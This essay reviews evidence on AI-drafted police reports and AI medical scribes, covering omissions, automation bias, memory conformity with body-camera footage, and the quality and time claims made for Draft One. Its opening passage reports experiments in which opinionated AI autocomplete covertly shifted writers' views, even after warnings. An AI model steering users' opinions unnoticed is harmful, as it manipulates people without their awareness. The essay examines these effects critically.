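Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings in a follow-up to the work on opinionated assistants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, with 1,485 and 1,097 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools with an assistant that favoured it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a smaller effect. Even the roughly 30% of writers who accepted none of the suggestions moved toward the assistant's view. About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

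For the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand. They told some participants that the assistant was biased before the writing task, and told others right after it. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions. Similarly, Röttger and colleagues found that warnings did not make people edit AI paragraphs about politics more often.

These results are discouraging for departments that hope a notice on the draft will make officers more careful. But none of the writers was describing something they had witnessed. People can change an opinion for good reasons, and a warning that an argument is one-sided does not give them another view to hold instead. A witness may remember what happened and be able to check the draft against that memory, which is perhaps why warnings have worked better against the misinformation effect than they did here.

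### What the draft leaves out

At the night stop, the officer caught the man's wrist before his hand reached the waistband. Nobody mentioned this aloud, so software that works from the audio cannot detect it. If the draft goes straight from the command to the pat-down, the report omits the officer's use of force. The missing fact would also have exposed the error in the waistband sentence, since the man's hand cannot have gone in if the officer caught it first.

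An officer who checks the draft sentence by sentence will not find this omission, because every sentence can be true while something important is missing. The officer has to recall the stop separately and then check whether the draft mentions the wrist. An INSERT prompt would help only if something in the transcript suggested a gap. An omission also leaves no statement to endorse or object to. A judge who reads the signed report cannot tell whether the officer forgot the wrist, thought it unimportant or preferred not to mention it.

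Doctors face the same problem with AI scribes, which turn the audio of a consultation into a clinical note for the doctor to edit and sign. *Beyond human ears* (2025) points out that audio-only scribes cannot capture a patient's body language or visible distress. *For the record* (2026), a review of these tools, notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

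It is unclear how common omissions are. Earlier audits of AI-written notes reported that they made up between 54 and 86% of all errors, whereas *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reported 23.1%. Fox and colleagues argue that differences in how strictly the auditors counted could explain the gap. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe and assessed 356 of its drafts. Accidental omissions were the most common problem, occurring in 18% of notes. The physicians had been at the consultations, so they could compare the drafts with what they remembered, but the figure counts only the omissions they noticed.

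Professionals seem to filter out the worst drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The drafts that clinicians chose to use contained 0.27 errors on average, against 0.69 for the others. However, subtle errors of clinical reasoning made up a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used. These included omissions, such as failing to refer a patient for more urgent care or to say what to do if symptoms got worse. Clinicians would naturally notice a clumsy or false sentence sooner than missing advice.

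Giving the software video can reduce omissions. According to *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a scribe that received video of simulated medication histories left out 10 of 2,160 pieces of information, although it got another 36 wrong. Video would have helped much less at the night stop.

### Witnesses who wrote statements with GPT-4

Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to the signer's situation, *Tell Me What I Missed*. They showed 28 people a silent, 36-second surveillance video of a robbery. In it, a person in a helmet enters a convenience store, people drop to the floor and a yellow liquid spills, but no weapon is clearly visible. After a 15-minute wait, the participants wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4.

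Thirteen people used the default version. The other 15 used a guided version, which the researchers had instructed to follow a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. It asked open questions about things the witness had already mentioned, such as what colour a vehicle was, and avoided leading questions, such as whether the vehicle was red. An hour after finishing their statements, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the video and rated their impressions of it.

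People composed their statements in five ways. Some submitted a text that GPT-4 had written entirely. Some pasted in the model's text and then changed details by hand. Some wrote most of the statement themselves and copied a few passages from the model. The rest wrote everything themselves, and either consulted the model's suggestions as they wrote or asked it only to improve the structure or language. One person who used it only for language said that witnesses should recall events alone, to keep the statement in the "first-person perspective".

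The two groups remembered the facts equally well, averaging 24.23 correct answers with the default version and 24.20 with the guided one. The guided group judged the intruder more favourably, averaging 10.00 on a three-question scale, compared with 8.15 for the default group (p = .043). In the guided group, people who felt they understood the event clearly also tended to score higher on the facts, with a correlation of 0.55. Zhou and colleagues did not find this link in the default group, where people who felt that way tended instead to rate GPT-4's output as more accurate.

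If these differences are real, a default chatbot might make witnesses harsher toward a suspect without making them less accurate about the facts. It might also make their confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy.

The evidence is very limited, though. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a true difference in memory of about three points in either direction. The researchers compared the groups on four kinds of impression and found a difference in one. If the four comparisons were independent and GPT-4's version made no difference, at least one would still reach p < .05 about 19% of the time. The correlation of 0.55 comes from only 15 people, so the true correlation could be close to zero or above 0.8. A correlation that is significant in one small group but not in another does not show that the groups differ.

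The study also had no group that wrote without AI, so the equal scores do not show that GPT-4 left people's memories unharmed. Both versions could have helped memory, harmed it, or had no effect. Participants took no memory test before using the model because a pilot study had suggested that the test itself might affect what they remembered.

The interviews showed that participants using the default version noticed impossible additions, such as sounds in a silent video, but were much less sure about plausible ones, such as the number of people in the shop or the colour of their clothes. They usually put these doubts down to poor memory. One person recognised that some details might have been added but "just didn't know how to correct it". Another, in the guided group, assumed their recollections were right because the model never corrected them, although it had no access to the video.

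Because GPT-4 had not seen the video, the witnesses had to recall something before it could write a useful statement. Draft One has a similar option, which generates a report from an officer's notes alone. But Draft One usually works from the recording, so an officer can receive a complete account without recalling anything. That draft will probably be more accurate than the ones these participants received, at least about what people said, but the officer will have done less remembering before reading it.

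### Professionals checking a machine's work

Doctors have more training in checking documents than the participants in these experiments, and more to lose from a mistake. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which primary care physicians used AI drafts to reply to patients, and most missed serious errors. Unlike an officer, who needs to remember the stop to find a mistake, these physicians had not witnessed anything and needed medical knowledge and information about the patient.

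Anchoring may also affect how doctors write. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients. The AI drafts were longer than the replies doctors wrote alone, and so were the replies doctors wrote from those drafts. The replies written from drafts were also more consistent with each other. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if left uncorrected.

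*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides the clearest figures on automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

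| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists followed a wrong rating more often than not, even with the image in front of them. Experience helped but did not solve the problem. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes a similar result with chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. Officers have only their memory to check many of the draft's details against, and a run of accurate drafts could win their trust as accurate ratings did with the radiologists.

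But rating a mammogram is difficult, and some of the images with wrong ratings may have been harder to read. Many details of a police stop are much clearer to someone who was there. A drafted account is also a narrative, and fluent prose might be more persuasive than a numerical rating, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested written drafts in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. Three readers, a qualified radiologist and two trainees, reported on 20 chest CT scans. They started half of their reports from a simulated AI draft and the other half from a standard template that described a normal scan. The AI drafts for half of the cases contained one to three planted errors. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports.

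The drafts did no detectable harm. Readers made an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with a draft and 0.38 with the template, a difference that could easily be chance. The median time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft. These results are encouraging for editing, but they rest on only about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, too few to show that readers reliably caught the planted errors. Four of the seven authors also worked part-time for a company that sells AI for radiology.

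The design may have made the task easier than an officer's. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, correct or not, which drew attention to false findings but could not flag missing ones. The readers also had the scan open beside the text, so they could check any doubtful sentence against it. Both groups edited existing text, since the template describes the lungs and heart as normal until someone changes it. The experiment therefore compared two starting texts and did not test writing from scratch.

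### What doctors have to catch in their own notes

A doctor who signs an AI scribe's note is in nearly the same position as a police officer who signs an AI-drafted report, because the doctor was at the consultation. To measure how many errors doctors would have to catch, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some consultations were recorded with actors playing the patients, and others were invented for the study. AI reviewers looked for errors in the 565 resulting notes, and each error then had to survive a deliberately hostile second review to be counted. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on the team upheld 20 of a random sample of 21 errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another.

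That percentage depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Fox and colleagues found that the share of notes in a sample containing an error ranged from 28 to 97%. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which many hospitals would give them. Without the invented identities and dates, which a record would have prevented, the rate falls to 24.8%.

Two of the three scribes made an error that closely resembles the waistband sentence. They recorded physical examinations in their notes on telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note included an examination section describing the rash. The software had turned something a person said into something a doctor observed, much as the model in the night-stop example turned a command into an action. That clinician should catch the mistake easily, because they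 should remember that they were not in the same room as the patient. A doctor who did examine the patient, but not quite as the note describes, would find the error harder to catch.

### Editors who correct a great deal

Many professionals distrust AI drafts or rewrite them heavily. In the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors and nurses typically used 12 to 20% of the AI-drafted replies that hospitals put in their inboxes. In one pilot, staff used 2.6% of drafts with few or no changes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) reports that staff needed to edit nearly all the drafts they used. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that the drafts often missed clinical context.

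These clinicians could ignore a poor draft and write a short reply themselves. An officer may be able to do the same, but a police report takes much longer to write, so discarding a draft creates more work for the officer.

Clinicians also extensively edit AI-drafted notes about their own consultations. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 62,811 sections of clinical notes. Clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences and added 165,939, an average of about 3.4 deletions and 2.6 additions per section. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) looked at changes in everyday and medical vocabulary. Even the moderate editors, who made up 84.5% of the clinicians, made such changes in 94.5% of sections.

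This is the best evidence that people who were present do more than simply approve a draft. The additions matter most because they supply something the draft lacked, which may have come from the clinician's memory or from the patient's record. Review can also remove many errors. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such software transcribes what someone said, so its mistakes may be easier to recognise than those of a model that composes a plausible account.

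Some people do better work with a draft. In a study of 13 retina specialists that Hu and colleagues describe, AI drafts that the experts edited got the highest overall quality ratings and took less time than replies the experts wrote alone. People who write without AI also make things up or get things wrong. Fox and colleagues cite a company's study of its own product that found false statements in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. Officers who write unaided would also make mistakes, but their mistakes would be independent.

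How much someone edits a text is a poor measure of how well they checked it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8.3% of the content of AI drafts, but reported no significant time savings because they still had to verify everything.

Other editors change a lot without improving the text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system in which an AI interviewed the patient and wrote the notes, and a physician who had not taken part in the conversation reviewed them. The physicians edited often, mainly to make the notes shorter and clearer. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited notes and found no significant improvement in the quality of care. A rule that officers must change a minimum share of the words could have the same result if they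 tidy the prose but keep the statement that the man's hand was inside his waistband.

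## Whether a recording makes the signer's memory unnecessary

Someone could accept that drafts change officers' memories and discourage checking, and still defend their use. They could argue that recordings are more accurate than memory and that the draft follows the recording. An officer who adopts the draft's version would then usually give a more accurate account, whether they defer to the draft or come to remember the event differently.

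### Is a recording more accurate than memory?

For anything a body camera captures clearly, the recording is the better source. The psychologist Kathy Pezdek wants officers to give their account before they see any footage. But she accepts in *Principles for Developing a Body-Worn Camera Policy for Police Officers* (2023), a set of slides for the San Francisco police, that an officer's account will "almost always be less accurate" than the footage.

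Experiments mostly find that people describe an event more accurately after watching their own footage of it. In *Law and (rec)order* (Adams, Paterson and MacDougall, 2020), 97 students watched a theft in a virtual-reality bar while wearing a simulated chest camera, then wrote police statements a week later. Students who had watched their footage averaged about 45 correct details and 98% accuracy in their final statements, compared with 29 correct details and 90% accuracy for the others. The US Department of Justice's *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings After an Incident* reports that 362 police recruits also made fewer factual errors after watching their footage. In another experiment, with 51 officers, watching the footage added detail but did not significantly improve accuracy.

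But a camera misses a lot. The Department of Justice notes that an officer may switch it on late, although many models save up to two minutes from before they are switched on. An officer who draws a weapon may block the lens with their arms. The camera also keeps pointing forward when the officer looks to the side. In the virtual bar, students' heads pointed 38 degrees away from their chests on average. Footage can also mislead, because a lens at chest height makes people look larger and a shaking picture makes a struggle look more intense.

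Watching footage seems to make people leave out what the camera missed. Things outside the camera's view made up 8% of the correct details in statements by students who had not watched their footage, compared with 4% for those who had. Some students wrote a statement first, then watched the footage and revised it. On average, they added about 10.5 correct details, but they also deleted 2.3 correct details and only 0.7 wrong ones. The correct details they deleted were ones the camera had not recorded. The number of deletions varied widely between students, so a few of them may account for much of the average. Their statements became more accurate overall but lost information that only the students could supply. Adams and colleagues call this "camera conformity".

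### When the officer's perception is the evidence

Some questions concern what the officer perceived as well as what happened. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge an officer's use of force "from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene", without hindsight. The test is objective, so the officer's motives do not decide it. But it depends on the circumstances the officer faced, and what the officer saw and heard helps to establish them.

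An accurate recording of an event can therefore be misleading about the officer's reasons. Suppose a bystander at the night stop muttered that the man had a knife, and the microphone picked this up but the officer did not hear it. A draft that mentioned the remark would be faithful to the recording, but it would give the officer a reason for the pat-down that they did not have at the time. Stanley warns that officers could use AI drafts in this way to justify an illegal search afterwards. An honest officer could do the same by mistake, if they read the remark in the draft and came to believe they had heard it.

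In a 2022 study that the Department of Justice describes, Pezdek and colleagues tested 61 officers' memories of two scenarios in a shooting simulator. The officers answered questions about each scenario immediately afterwards and again a short time later. Before the second set of questions, some of them watched body-camera video of one scenario. Watching the video generally made their answers more accurate, but it also led them to leave out more of what they had first recalled and to add more new details. Pezdek and colleagues concluded that the video had altered officers' memory of both the event and their own state of mind.

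The Department of Justice calls these results "definitive", which seems too strong for one study. Officers who have just watched a video may report what it showed without having lost their original memory. In a conference poster from Pezdek's university, *Cognitive Consequences of Viewing Body-Worn Camera Video Footage*, Hengerer (2018) found a narrower effect. People who played a video game simulating a police use of force, then watched a recording of their play, changed their accounts of their state of mind but not of the events. Both studies found changes in accounts of state of mind, which a recording cannot correct.

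Watching the video is not enough for someone else to recover the officer's perspective. In 2024, Pezdek and colleagues compared officers who took part in a simulated incident with civilians who watched the body-camera footage of it. The two groups gave different answers to many questions about what happened and the officer's state of mind.

### Should officers watch before they write?

Police leaders disagree about whether officers should watch footage before making a statement. In 2014, the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) recommended that they be allowed to, arguing that they would remember more and that innocent discrepancies would not damage their credibility. Supporters also compare footage to a return visit to the scene, which investigators have long used to jog witnesses' memories. PERF has since reversed its advice for critical incidents such as shootings, and now wants investigators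 to interview officers about their perceptions before they watch. According to the Department of Justice, the share of agencies that let officers watch first after such incidents fell from roughly 92% to 56% in about ten years, although the two figures come from different samples. The Major Cities Chiefs Association still recommended watching first in May 2024.

State laws conflict too. Florida requires departments to let officers watch footage of any event before reporting on it. Illinois once allowed this, but in 2021 it banned officers from watching before they report on shootings and other serious uses of force. Some people on the police side also oppose watching first. Calibre Press' *The Case for Delaying Video Review in Officer-Involved Critical Incident Investigations* (2026) argues that early viewing may lead officers to align their recollection with the footage. It recommends offering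 them the video right after the interview, partly to reassure them.

Most of this dispute concerns critical incidents. For routine reports, 89 to 99% of the departments in a federal grant programme let officers watch the recording before writing in each year from 2015 to 2020. A defender of AI drafts could fairly argue that departments were not protecting the independence of an officer's account of a minor theft from the recording anyway. But officers who were allowed to watch did not have to, and those in a hurry may often have written from memory. Every officer who uses an AI draft sees an account based on the recording.

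Writing a report before watching the footage does not seem to make it less accurate, and officers can still use the footage afterwards to improve it. In 2021, Vredeveldt and colleagues sent 102 Dutch officers in pairs to a simulated domestic-abuse call, with one officer in each pair wearing a camera. One officer wrote a report before seeing the footage and the other wrote after seeing it. The two kinds of report were about equally detailed and accurate, and the officers who had written first improved theirs further after watching. Farber (2024) and Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* both recommend that officers write first and then watch.

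These experiments also provide only indirect support for AI drafts, because the officers watched video. Footage lets a witness see and hear the event again, which may bring back other memories, whereas a draft only describes part of the audio in words that aren't the witness's own.

### Why officers want their reports to match

Officers have good reason to worry about discrepancies. *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports* (Anderson, Jones and Strange, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,580 Americans in total. In the first, 1,372 people read a report by a fictional officer who had shot a man in the leg, believing the man had a knife. The participants saw no footage, but the researchers told some of them that it showed a knife and others that it did not. The researchers also varied whether the officer had watched the footage before or after writing the report.

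When the footage supposedly showed no knife, people trusted the report less and were more willing to punish the officer. Forty-six percent said a court should find him guilty, compared with 18% of those who thought the footage matched the report. About half ranked "the officer thought he saw a knife" as the most likely explanation, and only 19% ranked lying first.

The other 208 people watched real footage of an officer hitting a man with a baton, then read a report that mentioned a knife. The video showed no knife but did not rule one out. As before, telling people that the report and the footage conflicted reduced their trust in the report, but this time it did not affect whether they wanted to punish the officer. The force was less severe than a shooting, and people could see how unclear the video was, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Neither group received the legal instructions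 that jurors would get.

In both experiments, people thought it more reasonable for officers to watch footage after writing their reports than before. In the first experiment, however, watching beforehand did not reduce trust in the officer. An officer who conforms to the recording therefore avoids the penalty for a mismatch and loses little by giving up independence. An AI draft based on that recording gives the officer the same advantage with less effort. However, in Claremont Graduate University's *Using Virtual Reality to Shed Light on the Provocative Subject*, Pezdek says that a report exactly matching the video would be suspicious, because perception and memory are not that precise.

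A false report can also influence how people interpret the footage. Jones and colleagues used the same baton video, in which a drunk young man refuses to cooperate but is clearly not violent. The officer's report said the man had hit him, and the researchers added a claim that the man was carrying a knife. They then asked participants six questions whose possible answers included details found only in the report. The two experiments had 408 and 947 participants, respectively.

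| What people saw | False answers out of six, first experiment | False answers out of six, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
| Video only | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Report, then video | about 1.9 | about 2.3 |
| Video, then report | about 2.3 | about 2.5 |

Seeing the video reduced the report's influence by between a third and a half but did not eliminate it, even when people watched the video first. They may have remembered seeing a knife, or they may have concluded that the man had one out of view. *Even With Police Body-Cam Footage, Witnesses Can Be Misled* (Choi, 2017) reports that the researchers had not yet distinguished between these possibilities. In either case, a supervisor who reads a signed report before playing the footage may not be judging the footage independently of the report.

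### Does the draft follow the recording?

Draft One uses only the audio, so its drafts can at best report what people said, and the model can get even that wrong, as it did with the officer's command at the night stop.

Systems that analyse video as well as sound could in principle follow a recording more closely. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four such systems on 27 publicly released recordings from British police body cameras, totalling 118 minutes. Each system produced a transcript and a list of events, such as a handcuffing or a roadside search, with start and end times.

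| System | Reported events the recording did not support | Utterances with the wrong speaker | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own | 13.6% | 27.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% | 12.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% | 13.7% |

Another AI model watched and listened to the recording to check the events the system reported. It counted 13.6% of them as unsupported, but that figure includes partly supported, uncertain and duplicate events, so not all of them were inventions. On 100 events that people also judged, the model agreed with them on 96. It wrongly accepted one of the 25 that people had judged unsupported, but 25 events are too few to show how often it makes that mistake.

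To measure speaker errors, Mustafa and Husain checked whether the system had attributed each utterance in a corrected transcript to the right kind of speaker (an officer, a member of the public or someone else). Missed utterances also counted as errors. The best system got nearly all the words right but still made speaker errors on more than one utterance in four. In a police report, such an error could present an officer's warning as a suspect's threat.

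The test covered four experimental systems and did not include Draft One, so these figures are not Draft One's error rates. Police had not used the best of the four. Mustafa and Husain designed the test to be hard, with many violent or high-profile incidents, and 24 of the 27 recordings came from news outlets that may have edited them. Routine stops should be easier. But the researchers used the same recordings when designing their instructions to the models, which may have made the systems look more accurate than they are. The test does show that having the whole recording, including video, does not guarantee a faithful account of it. It did not measure errors in reports that officers have filed.

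Mustafa and Husain also had to rely on people correcting a machine's work to create their reference answers. Two AI models proposed a list of events for each recording, and two annotators corrected it against the video. The researchers caution that this can anchor annotators to the models' list, lead them to overlook events the models did not propose, and preserve the models' interpretations, especially of force. Nobody listed the events from the raw footage first, and the paper does not report how many events the annotators changed. The annotators could replay the video as often as they liked, which an officer cannot do with a memory.

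Even a draft that matches the recording perfectly might be wrong about the event. Mustafa and Husain point out that an event supported by the recording is faithful to the recording, but not necessarily to what happened. An event the recording doesn't support may also be true. For example, the footage of the night stop would not support "The officer caught his wrist," but he may have done so.

### A better report or a second source

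An invented example shows how a draft can make a report more accurate overall but less accurate on the details the recording missed. Suppose a report contains 100 details, and the recording covers 80 of them. The draft is right about 97% of those 80, but only 60% of the other 20, which the model has inferred. The officer correctly remembers 85% of each group. If the officer signs the draft unchanged, the report is 89.6% accurate, compared with 85% from memory alone. But on the 20 details that the recording missed, it is only 60% accurate instead of 85%. If the officer had followed the draft on the recorded details and their memory on the rest, the report would have been 94.6% accurate.

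Officers who change their accounts to match the draft can become more accurate on average but less accurate about events that only they witnessed. Even where the draft is right, an officer who simply follows it does not provide a second source of evidence.

For some details, footage can replace the signer's check. For example, anyone can play the recording to hear what the officer said before the pat-down and compare it with the report. Their answer will be better than the officer's memory if the words are audible and the recording is complete at that point. They have to check the recording itself, since a transcript or an AI summary could repeat the draft's mistake. Watching the footage before reading the report would also help, although the baton experiments suggest that this would not fully protect them from a false report.

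Footage cannot replace the officer's memory when the question is where a hand went in the dark, what the officer felt through a jacket, or whether the officer heard a bystander. It can sometimes show that the officer's answer is implausible. It also provides some protection against an account that may be self-serving, especially if the officer has to commit to that account before finding out what the camera missed. But if the officer takes the answer from the AI draft, the answer isn't based on evidence.

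This assumes somebody watches the footage. In a year-long trial in London that Mustafa and Husain cite, 814 officers made 48,281 recordings totaling 12,212 hours, or about 15 hours per officer. Officers said prosecutors and investigators often couldn't view the recordings. The Metropolitan Police then announced plans to buy around 20,000 cameras. If officers used each camera as much as those in the trial did, they would record about 300,000 hours a year.

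An unwatched recording still has some value, because an officer who knows that a defence lawyer may ask for it later has a reason to be careful. But nobody can use it to correct the report without playing it. In a minor case that ends in a quick guilty plea, the man from the night stop could be convicted on a statement in the report that nobody has checked against either the footage or the officer's memory.

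## What police use of drafting tools has shown

Officers have been signing AI-drafted reports since early 2024, and researchers have now tested some of the vendors' promises about quality and speed.

### How far the tools have spread

Nobody keeps a public count of the police departments that draft reports with AI, and Fair and Just Prosecution's June 2025 briefing, *AI Generated Police Reports*, said there was no way to know the number. The most reliable figure is still the 326 agencies that were piloting Draft One in early 2025, under 2% of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States.

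Axon's AI sales have grown quickly since. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* puts bookings for the AI Era Plan at about $750 million in its first full year. Morningstar's *The maker of Taser stun guns says it's becoming an AI company* puts the company's total bookings at $7.4 billion, so the plan made up around a tenth. But the plan also covers translation and evidence review, so its bookings don't show how many officers use it to draft reports. Axon (2026) said in its first-quarter 2026 results that Draft One was expanding into healthcare.

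Local reports suggest that adoption is steady but far from universal. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (September 2026) describes a "small but growing number" of departments in Michigan. Some departments have also widened their use. Police in Boulder, Colorado, began using Draft One for minor incidents in January 2024. Their chief told the US Justice Department's COPS Office that the reports had impressed district attorneys, so the department "decided to use it for everything". Officers have since used it for a sexual assault case.

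Other prosecutors are more wary. Those in King County, Washington, have refused AI-assisted narratives since 2024. Kym Worthy, the prosecutor for Wayne County, Michigan, warned local police chiefs that AI errors could jeopardise cases and is writing a policy on the subject, according to the Daily Press.

Truleo and Policereports.ai were already competing with Axon in 2024. Truleo can turn an officer's voicemail into a report, so the officer has to recall the incident before any draft exists. In England, Hertfordshire Constabulary has tested ADA, software from Anathem that writes statements for victims of domestic abuse to sign. Some officers use public chatbots instead, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

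### Two blinded studies of quality

Axon and a team of academics have each asked experts to rate police reports without telling them which ones AI had helped write. The two studies reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

| | Axon's study | The independent study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 24 experts in policing, criminal law, and equity and inclusion | 92 police supervisors |
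| Reports | 59 with Draft One, 59 without | 20 with Draft One, 60 without |
| Where the reports came from | Customers who share data with Axon | A randomised trial |
| Higher scores with AI | Terminology, coherence | None |
| Lower scores with AI | None | Accuracy |
| Little or no difference | Completeness, neutrality, objectivity | Overall quality |

In *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, Axon compared reports that officers had written with Draft One to reports of similar types and lengths that officers had written without it. Two experts scored each report from 1 to 5 on five measures. The Draft One reports averaged 4.20 for terminology and 4.05 for coherence, while the others averaged 3.97 and 3.75. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the study as covering 113 pairs of reports, but it had only 59 reports of each kind, so 113 is more likely to be the number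 of ratings.

The five measures did not include accuracy, which the experts could not have tested because they had only the text. Axon nevertheless credits its careful calibration of the software with ensuring that the narratives "remain factual and reliable". Axon also did not assign officers to use Draft One at random, so officers who chose to use it may have differed from those who did not, or may have used it for easier cases.

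The criminologist Ian Adams, a former police officer now at the University of South Carolina, worked on the independent study, published in 2026. Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026) attributes it in the headline to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), but the ACLU only publicised it. The reviewers were sergeants or above and had spent an average of 21.8 years approving reports. Across 354 ratings, they did no better than chance at identifying which reports AI had helped to write.

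Raters found no reliable difference in overall quality, but rated the AI-drafted reports significantly lower on accuracy (p = .038). In the summary that the ACLU quotes, Adams estimates that this moves a report from about the 50th percentile for perceived accuracy to the 36th. The AI-drafted reports also used longer words and were harder to read.

Neither study's significant results are very secure. When researchers test five or six independent measures, the chance that at least one will reach p < .05 by luck is about 23 to 26%. A common correction would require a p-value below about .01, and neither Axon's two gains (p = .033 and .019) nor the loss of accuracy would meet that threshold. Adams and colleagues also point out that AI-drafted reports did worse on all six measures, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the measures were independent. But they probably aren't,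 because a supervisor who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down on several measures at once. With only 20 AI-drafted reports, a few bad ones could also have made a large difference.

The supervisors were rating how accurate the reports seemed, not checking them against footage. A reader who was not at the scene can notice a contradiction, a vague passage or an unlikely sequence of events. "The man reached into his waistband" has none of these faults, so a report containing it could score well even if the man did not, while a true but clumsy report could score badly. If the AI-drafted reports really were less accurate, though, the officers' review had not removed the errors, because officers had used these reports in the field.

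The ACLU takes the ratings as a sign that polished AI prose does not fool experienced police managers. I find the approval rates more worrying. The supervisors approved only about 22% of the reports, but they approved AI-drafted ones just as often as the rest. They noticed that the AI-drafted reports were less complete, but this did not change their decisions. A supervisor who reads only the text is therefore unlikely to correct an error that an officer leaves in a draft.

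### Where the saved time would come from

When Axon launched Draft One, it advertised that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, had cut their report-writing time by 82%. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*, that figure came from officers' own estimates. Users in the evaluation by Kulkarni and colleagues said they saved 21.93 minutes per report, or about 42%. Axon now promises on its website to halve the time.

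In May 2026, MarketBeat reported a broader claim by Axon's president, Josh Isner, that Draft One can save officers 20 to 30% of their time. If officers spend 30 to 40% of a shift on reports, as Police Magazine estimated, the software would have to eliminate at least half of that work to save that much time.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes the first randomised trial of these claims, with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Forty-two used Draft One and 43 wrote reports as usual. The researchers used time stamps to measure how long officers took between opening and submitting each of 755 reports.

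The researchers found no significant difference in report-writing time between officers who used Draft One and those who didn't. The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes, but it had a standard error of 40 minutes because the times varied so much. When the researchers left out the longest 5% of reports, the officers using Draft One were about three minutes slower, with a margin of error of about seven minutes. Reports in the comparison group took about 47 minutes in that analysis, so the result is hard to reconcile with a saving of half, let alone 82%.

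Adams and colleagues suggest that many officers already used templates for common incidents, and that much of the work is entering data about people and property, which Draft One did not do. The trial therefore cannot show whether officers finished the narrative itself faster. The officers had also just learned to use Draft One, which was built on GPT-4. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so today's drafts probably need fewer corrections.

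*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up survey in which 48% of the officers who had used Draft One said it saved them time. Adams says in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that these officers were wrong. But an average saving near zero could hide some officers becoming faster and others slower. The survey does show that a department should not rely on officers' impressions when deciding whether the software works.

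Manchester decided not to buy Draft One. Adams says the quoted price was about 11% of what the department had left after paying its staff. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that Anchorage, Alaska, gave up Draft One after a three-month trial. According to EFF, Anchorage's deputy chief found that the tool saved no time, partly because officers had to add what they had seen.

In Hertfordshire, officers interview victims of non-urgent incidents by video call. Software called ADA turns the audio into a statement, which the officer edits before the victim signs it. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) estimated that the first version of ADA added 18.5 minutes per incident, but too few incidents involved ADA for this to be a firm figure. An officer with dyslexia reported saving a huge amount of time, whereas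 experienced writers tended to save less because they spent longer correcting the drafts.

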